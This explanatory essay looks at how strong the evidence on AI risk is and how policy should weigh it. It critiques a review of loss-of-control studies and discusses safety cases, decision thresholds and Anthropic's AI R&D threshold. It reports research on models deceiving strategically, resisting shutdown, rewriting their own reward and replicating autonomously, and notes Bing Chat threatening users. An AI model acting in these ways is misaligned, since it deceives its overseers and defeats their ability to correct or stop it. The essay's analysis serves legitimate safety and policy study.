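Some risks have to be assessed before anyone has seen the harm. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to assess four systemic risks, including loss of control. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. Some studies covered several properties, which gave 25 combinations of study and property.

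Three of the authors rated each combination for construct validity, external validity and *content validity*, the degree to which a test covers all the important parts of a construct. The possible ratings were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and a majority vote settled each one. Fixed rules then turned the ratings into a verdict on each study:

- Any "insufficient" rating made the evidence *speculative*.
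- Two or more "reasonable" ratings made the property *highly plausible* if the study supported it, or *highly implausible* if the study counted against it.
- Any other combination made it *weakly plausible* or *weakly implausible*.

A property could get a "highly" verdict only if at least one study got that verdict and no study of adequate quality pointed the other way. It got a "weakly" verdict if the best evidence was weak and mostly pointed in one direction. It got a "speculative" verdict if every study was speculative or if the evidence on the two sides was roughly equal.

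These verdicts describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. "Weakly plausible" means that there is some evidence for a property but it has serious limitations. It doesn't mean that the property is unlikely. The last two columns of the table show how the researchers thought the verdicts would change with stricter or looser ratings.

| Property | Studies for and against | Verdict | Stricter | Looser |
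|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: planning and acting independently | 3 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication: making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization: learning an unintended goal that fitted the training | 1 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
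| Persuasion: changing people's minds | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking: exploiting flaws in the reward used for training | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation: resisting shutdown | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness: knowing about itself and its circumstances, and using this knowledge | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
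| Strategic deception: creating false beliefs to achieve something | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues summarise the overall evidence for loss of control as weakly plausible. They do not calculate this from the eight verdicts, because nobody has established how the properties combine.

The evidence is broadest for strategic deception, but in most of the studies the researchers had prompted or strongly steered the model to deceive. In one study of reward hacking, researchers trained models on tasks that were easy to cheat at. The models went on to rewrite their own reward in fewer than 1% of trials, which nobody had trained them to do, and further training did not eliminate this behaviour. Tests of situational awareness are hard to interpret because a model that recognises a public test may be remembering it from its training data.

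No study got a "reasonable" rating for external validity. Better experiments could improve external validity, but only to a limited extent, because researchers can't responsibly release a model to find out whether it would spread.

### How far to trust the verdicts

Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Taken literally, this definition may already be met, since new models often surprise their developers. The review then narrows the subject to systems that resist control to gain or keep power. It leaves out gradual loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer intervene effectively. Evidence about gradual loss would come largely from social scientists studying companies and governments. The definition therefore also determines which disciplines contribute to the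 conclusion.

The researchers searched for studies until August 2025. They favoured studies that had influenced the debate on AI safety and left out those that did not discuss loss of control. They admit that this probably favours striking positive results, but argue that the evidence was still weak. However, their selection may help to explain why the evidence points towards danger, though not why it is weak. For five of the eight properties, the review contains no study with a negative result. Two studies supply six of the 25 judgements, and the verdict on self-preservation depends entirely on them, so a flaw in either would affect the findings on several properties.

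All three raters agreed on 45 of the 75 ratings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.24, or 0.67 by a measure better suited to ratings that cluster in one category, as these did. After the votes, 63 of the 75 ratings were "proceed with caution", so "weakly plausible" was close to the default verdict for any study with a positive result. The raters scored separately but were not fully independent, because they drew partly on the same AI-written assessments of the studies. All three are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

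Majority voting caused a less obvious problem. The review's only "highly" verdict on a study went to work by Phuong and colleagues, who found that models failed tests of situational awareness. Applying the rules to each rater's own scores gives a different result:

| | Construct | Content | External | Verdict by the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Reasonable | Caution | Caution | Weakly implausible |
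| Rater 2 | Reasonable | Reasonable | Caution | Highly implausible |
| Rater 3 | Caution | Reasonable | Caution | Weakly implausible |
| Majority vote | Reasonable | Reasonable | Caution | Highly implausible |

Two of the three raters gave scores that imply the weaker verdict, but voting on each kind of validity separately produced the stronger one. The same happened with one study of persuasion and one of reward hacking, where two raters' scores imply "speculative" but the vote produced "weakly plausible". Voting on whole verdicts would not have changed the result for either property, because each has another study in its favour. Situational awareness would have had three weak studies against it and two for it, and it is unclear from the rules whether that counts as roughly equal.

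It is also the only property for which stricter ratings reverse the conclusion. Stricter ratings make the evidence against it stronger, which is odd because a strict reader should also trust the negative studies less. This can happen only if the positive studies fail the stricter standard while the best negative study still meets it.

The studies cover models released up to mid-2025, which the review calls one generation behind, though by October 2026 the gap was larger. Age matters most for negative results, because a newer model may well succeed where an older one failed. The verdicts on autonomous replication and situational awareness depend on such failures, so they are probably the most out of date. The verdict on persuasion is also dated because it predates the experiments in which AI beat champion debaters. The review is most useful as a record of what was wrong with the tests in 2025,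 and others can use its published rules to add newer studies.

### Sound steps, unsound chain

Uuk and colleagues were right not to add the eight verdicts together. Reynolds explains why an argument as a whole may not be well supported even when there is good evidence for each step. For example, companies often reason from a benchmark score to an ability, from the ability to how a product will perform, and from there to whether it is safe to use with human review.

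Findings from separate studies can leave a gap in the argument they are combined to support. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos from a product built on that model. These results don't show that the reviewed memos are reliable, because neither study measured how often the product misses important cases. If its search misses one on 20% of requests, and the lawyers check only the citations they see, a fifth of the final memos will have a serious defect.

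Companies do make this kind of mistake. Reynolds cites companies that advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools searched trusted databases. An independent evaluation later found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries to two of the tools.

Reynolds proposes finding such gaps by recording five things at both ends of every step in an argument: what was tested, on which cases, under what conditions, with what outcome and during what period. If any of these differs between the two ends, the argument needs evidence to bridge the difference.

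An argument can fail even when all five match. In a hypothetical example, two systems each draft 100 memos for the same requests, and the same lawyers review all the memos.

| | Benchmark score | Defective drafts | Defects caught | Defects left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger system | High | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Weaker system | Low | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The lawyers catch 45 of the 50 defects, or 90%. Someone who applied that rate to both systems would expect one remaining defect from the stronger system and four from the weaker one. In fact the stronger system leaves more, because half of its defects are missing cases, which are hard to notice, while the weaker system invents citations that any lawyer can check. In symbols,

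P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B)

where B is the benchmark score, D is the state of the draft, Z is the state of the final memo, and the sum covers every possible state of the draft. A study of review usually estimates P(Z | D), without the score. Using it here is safe only if the score gives no further information about the final memo once the state of the draft is known.

Averages can hide the information needed to spot this. In one experiment that Reynolds cites, researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. A model's overall score typically changed by less than one percentage point, but its results on individual questions moved up or down by an average of nearly seven points. If a developer published only the overall score, a law firm could not tell which kinds of question the model now answered less reliably.

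Often the best solution is to test the product where people will use it. In Reynolds's main example, which uses invented results, a law firm tries an AI assistant on 200 requests about termination clauses and 200 about notice periods. The firm will accept serious defects in at most 3% of reviewed memos. On termination clauses it finds one defect, and the rate is very probably below 2.35%, so the firm can use the assistant for these requests. On notice periods it finds 18, and the rate is very probably above 5.9%, so it can't. When irrelevant cases are mixed into the search results for termination clauses, the firm finds two defects. The upper limit on the rate is then 3.11%, so the firm can't tell whether the rate is acceptable.

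None of these conclusions relies on the benchmark score. The local study replaces the argument from the benchmark rather than confirming it, so the firm has still learned nothing about whether the model has a general ability to reason about law. Reynolds admits that a company could keep narrowing a claim until it passed, and that nobody has yet tested whether these audits improve decisions.

### Risk models

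Evaluators can't test locally for an outcome that would be a disaster, but they can write a *risk model*, which is a theory of how the property being measured could lead, step by step, to harm in the real world. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, AI institutes from ten jurisdictions, including the United States and the EU, have not agreed on whether evaluations should use risk models.

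A simple risk model for malware might be

successful attacks per year = people who try × share who get working malware × share of those who succeed with it.

Suppose 1,000 novices attempt a malware attack each year. Without AI, 1% get working malware and 10% of those succeed, which gives one successful attack a year. If AI raises the 1% to 3%, there will be three. This estimate assumes that novices who got their malware from a chatbot are as good at using it as those who wrote it themselves. They may be worse, which would be another case where each step is sound but the conclusion isn't. But because the assumption is explicit in the model, people can question or test it.

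*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to connect such a model to benchmarks. Experts look at a benchmark task and estimate how much an AI system that can do it would change each number in the model. They give a best guess and a range, discuss their reasons, and then estimate again. The researchers combine the second set of estimates. A full model often has tens of numbers, and each needs estimates for five levels of AI capability.

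The results can be very uncertain. If the experts think the 3% could be anything from 1.5% to 6%, and the 10% anything from 5% to 20%, the malware model gives between 0.75 and 12 attacks a year. Asking more experts won't help much if they all rely on the same benchmark and misread it in the same way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling for advanced AI as still at an early stage, with little or no historical data on rare disasters and little research on the limits of expert estimates.

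### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as having claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. The main claim might be that a chatbot won't help novices attack hospitals. It would rest on narrower claims, such as that the model can't write working malware, and test results would support those.

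This format makes gaps easier to see, because a critic can point to the exact claim that lacks support. But engineers developed safety cases for machines whose designers specified how they should behave. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it, and that a supplier may update the model without the knowledge of the company using it. Either can invalidate an argument that was sound when written. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) adds that AI alignment researchers' use of ideas from safety engineering has so far had significant limitations.

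Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that its models lacked the abilities needed for *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the company had itself identified important *defeaters*, or reasons to doubt the argument, but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. The reviewers replied that nobody can accept the remaining risk while defeaters are unresolved. They also found no analysis of which claims mattered most or how much confidence each one needed.

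Some defeaters are easier to fix than others. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the defeaters in a safety case for AI agents working in a company. One is that the agents may act too fast for anyone to stop them, even if they hide nothing. Engineers could address this by making the agents wait for approval. Another is that the case gives no reason for its target of 1 in 10,000. More test results wouldn't supply one, because the acceptable level of risk depends partly on what people value.

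Another defeater on the list is that working with the agents may change how employees behave in ways nobody can foresee. It is described there as one that no evidence or better argument can remove. For example, employees who have approved 1,000 harmless actions may approve the next one without reading it. The company can watch for such changes after release, but its safety case can't show in advance that they won't happen.

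## How strong must the evidence be before acting on it?

A scientist and a regulator can agree on what the evidence shows and still act differently, because their mistakes have different consequences. Suppose a psychologist and a regulator both think there is a 10% chance that a companion chatbot makes teenagers much lonelier. The psychologist doesn't publish this as a finding, because it is probably false and other researchers might waste years building on it. The regulator makes the company put a warning in the app, because an unnecessary warning would do little harm and the loneliness would be serious if it were real.

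### Inductive risk

Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. In 1953, Richard Rudner argued that this risk forces scientists to make value judgements. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people need much more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

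Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses at all. They can report a probability and leave the decision to someone else, as the psychologist could do by publishing the 10%. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has to accept that 10% is about right, and so still has to decide how strong the evidence for that must be.

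In 2000, Heather Douglas pointed out that value judgements also enter at earlier stages of research. In one of her examples, from studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats, pathologists disagreed about whether certain slides of liver tissue showed tumours. Counting doubtful slides as tumours makes a false alarm more likely, while leaving them out makes missing a real danger more likely. People who label chatbot replies as harmful or harmless face the same choice with borderline replies, and they make it before a regulator reads that, say, 4% of replies were harmful.

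Researchers also make this trade-off when they choose a significance threshold. With the same number of participants, a stricter threshold reduces the risk of a false alarm but increases the risk of missing a real harm. A trial just large enough to detect a certain harm 80% of the time at the usual threshold of 0.05 will detect it only about half the time at 0.005, the threshold that the guidelines for AI trials recommend. Recruiting about 70% more participants would bring the detection rate back to 80%.

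### When a precaution is worth its cost

A simple rule for the regulator is to take a precaution if

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the danger is real, L is the loss that the precaution would avoid if it is, and C is the cost of the precaution. If the warning costs 1 and would avoid a loss of 50, it is worth requiring when p is above 1/50, or 2%. At 10%, the regulator can expect to lose 5 by doing nothing and 1 by acting.

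The threshold depends on the action as well as the danger. If the warning prevented only half of the loss, L would be 25 and the threshold would be 4%. A ban that prevented the full loss at a cost of 20 would need a probability above 40%, so evidence that barely justifies the warning wouldn't justify the ban. Civil courts, which ask whether a claim is probably true, in effect treat wrongly accepting a claim and wrongly rejecting it as equally bad.

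The fact that 2% is lower than the 5% significance level doesn't mean the regulator is being stricter than a scientist, because the two percentages measure different things. The 2% is a probability that the danger is real, given the evidence, while the 5% is the probability of getting a significant result if there is no danger. Suppose researchers run trials of 1,000 chatbots, 100 of which are harmful, and each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real harm.

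| | Significant result | No significant result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chatbots | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless chatbots | 45 | 855 |
| Share that are harmful | 64% | 2.3% |

Even a chatbot whose trial found no significant harm has a 2.3% chance of being harmful, which is above the regulator's threshold. The scientist could correctly report that the trial did not establish harm, and the regulator could reasonably require the warning anyway. If harmful chatbots were rarer, that chance would be lower and the warning might not be worthwhile.

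### Where the rule breaks down

Applying the rule requires a probability, and for new dangers nobody may have a reliable one. If experts' estimates range from 0.1% to 10% and the threshold is 2%, the rule doesn't settle whether to act. A regulator can still look for precautions cheap enough to be worthwhile at every estimate. If the avoidable loss is 50, a precaution that costs 0.04 is worthwhile even at a probability of 0.1%.

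The threshold is also hard to apply when the possible loss is very large. If the avoidable loss is a million times the cost, the threshold is one in a million, and nobody can tell whether the probability of an unprecedented disaster is one in a million or one in a billion. Any sufficiently terrible story could then justify almost any precaution. Two such stories could justify opposite precautions, such as stopping AI research for fear of an accident and speeding it up for fear of a hostile country.

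The rule also compares acting now with never acting, although regulators can often wait and learn more. Suppose a precaution costs 4 and would avoid a loss of 50, and the danger has a 10% chance of being real. The expected loss without the precaution is 5, more than the precaution's cost, so under the rule the regulator should act. But if a study costing 0.5 could settle the question before any harm occurred, it would be better to do the study first and take the precaution only if the danger was real, at an expected cost of 0.5 + 10% × 4, or 0.9.

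Waiting is a mistake if the harm will come before the results and nobody can undo it. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.5 + 5 = 5.5, so the regulator should take the precaution now. Precautions can also be hard to reverse, for example if a ban drives a country's engineers abroad. Differences like these are one reason to set different thresholds for different risks, as the review of evidence on loss of control recommends.

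### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued for evidence-based AI policy, guided by scientific understanding, in an online article in 2024 and in *Science* in 2025. The 2024 article asks for a high standard of evidence about risks before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) defines rigorous evidence as information from transparent, replicable and sound methods, and scientific consensus as general agreement among experts based on that evidence as it accumulates. Bommasani concedes that both often emerge slowly.

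Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get. AI companies hold much of it and can choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and some have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded after its tenth launch, and engineers neglected safety warnings partly because of those successes.

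Casper and colleagues also give historical precedents. In 1965, a cancer doctor testified to the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues compare these statements to a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI safety bill, partly because of little scientific evidence for the harms it addressed. In the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, industries promoted doubt to delay regulation.

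These precedents show that people can misuse demands for evidence, but they help less in deciding what to do when the evidence really is weak. The US Surgeon General had already concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so by 1965 the evidence met a high standard and the tobacco industry was refusing to accept it. Ozone depletion is a closer parallel to the more speculative dangers of AI, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the warnings proved right, so their examples can't show how often warnings prove wrong.

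### The costs of acting too early

In 1976, an outbreak of swine flu at an American army base led the government to start vaccinating the whole country. More than 40 million people received the vaccine before the campaign stopped. The feared epidemic never came, but the vaccine was followed by about one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare and serious nerve disorder, for every 100,000 people who received it, or several hundred cases in all. The precaution may still have been reasonable given what officials knew, since an epidemic could have killed far more people.

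Delaying a useful AI system can also cause deaths. If a regulator suspended the brain-scan system from the earlier example after its first missed tumour, nine more of every 100 patients with operable tumours would die during the suspension, because doctors miss more tumours than the system does. The regulator might never learn that the suspension was a mistake, because these patients' families wouldn't know that the system would have found the tumour.

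Acting on weak evidence can also produce a rule that requires the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found many harmlessness tests mostly reflected a model's general capabilities. A law setting a minimum score on such a test would have favoured capable models over safe ones and given companies a reason to train for the score. Compliance also tends to be harder for small developers than for large ones, so a mistaken rule can reduce competition without making anyone safer.

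### Where the two papers agree

Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from *process regulation*, which limits how they do it. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not always a decisive one. But they see it as a reason to adopt process regulation, because requirements such as registering models, assessing risks and reporting incidents produce the missing evidence. They found that by February 2025 the EU had at least partly adopted 14 of 15 such measures, and the United States had adopted one.

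The article in *Science* also argues that policy should help generate evidence, for example by encouraging companies to test models before release. Both papers therefore support measures that produce information, and accept that the case for waiting is stronger for more restrictive measures. The simple decision rule leads to a similar conclusion, because a less burdensome measure has a lower threshold.

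They disagree more about what to do when a restrictive measure might be needed but there isn't yet strong evidence for it. Casper and colleagues worry that vague research goals, such as the 2024 article's call for a taxonomy of risks, could be used to postpone action indefinitely. Casper and colleagues' own proposals may also be more burdensome than they suggest. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to do the most burdensome things on the list, but those promises are little evidence of the burden on a smaller company that builds an advanced model.

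### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

A recent decision by the AI company Anthropic shows how the wording of a threshold can determine which evidence counts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. The worry is that such AI could make other dangerous abilities arrive very quickly. One way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has three conditions:

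- Anthropic must "observe or expect" capabilities improving at double the rate that it would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that the automation of research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

METR, the nonprofit that ran the trials with software developers, examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmarks, the speedup was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed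 about 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that number very uncertain.

METR published these estimates on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had stated a day before the filing that this model did not meet the threshold, and Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

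The table shows what the same evidence would have meant under other wordings.

| If the threshold required... | Evidence | Met in early November 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who say they are twice as productive | Informal polls: about 12 times | Yes |
| A best estimate of at least double | 1.9 on the index, about 2 overall | Too close to call |
| 95% confidence in at least a doubling | Lower limit of 1.5 | No |
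| A doubling that the data don't rule out | Upper limit of 2.8 | Yes |
| A doubling that the company expects | Forecasts and the overall rate of progress | Yes, according to Anthropic |
| A model that can replace all the researchers | Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2 | No, and it doesn't seem close |

The polls come from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and METR considered them very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey that was poorly framed and had a poor sample size. The policy sensibly excludes such figures by defining the doubling in terms of progress rather than productivity. Researchers who work twice as fast don't necessarily make twice as much progress, for example if they spend the time they save waiting for computers.

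The result also depends on the baseline. METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the right baseline were 20% higher, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold concerns a change in the overall pace of progress. If AI kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed to half its former rate, AI would have doubled the pace, but the threshold would not be met.

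When the threshold is an acceleration of exactly 2, even rounding can affect whether it has been met. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at "not yet" a factor of 2, while the private version said it was plausibly higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, which is below 2 but rounds to it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not. By November, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is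 Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

A good reason to let expectations count is that benchmark results appear only after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for an observed doubling could act too late. Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic mainly to plans such as ambitious security research, keeping logs of all critical AI development and testing its safeguards harder. These cost money, but failing to notice that AI research was no longer under human control would be much worse. By the simple decision rule, a fairly low forecast probability would justify them.

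The drawback is that outsiders can't check the forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Zinner, the redacted evidence included forecasts for future models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, which would increase the danger.

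Bommasani's definition of rigorous evidence excludes evidence that outsiders can't see or replicate, even if it is accurate. A government that insisted on rigorous evidence would therefore have to set aside the best available estimate of how fast AI is accelerating its own development. Casper and colleagues propose that companies give the authorities their full documentation and publish a redacted version, which would reduce this problem by letting officials check the forecasts without competitors seeing them.

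Anthropic's policy sets a higher standard for delaying development than for declaring that the threshold has been met. It commits the company to delay if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one has good safety measures. The company might pause in other circumstances but hasn't promised to. Even conclusive proof that AI had doubled the pace of research would not be enough to trigger either commitment, because both also require evidence about competitors.
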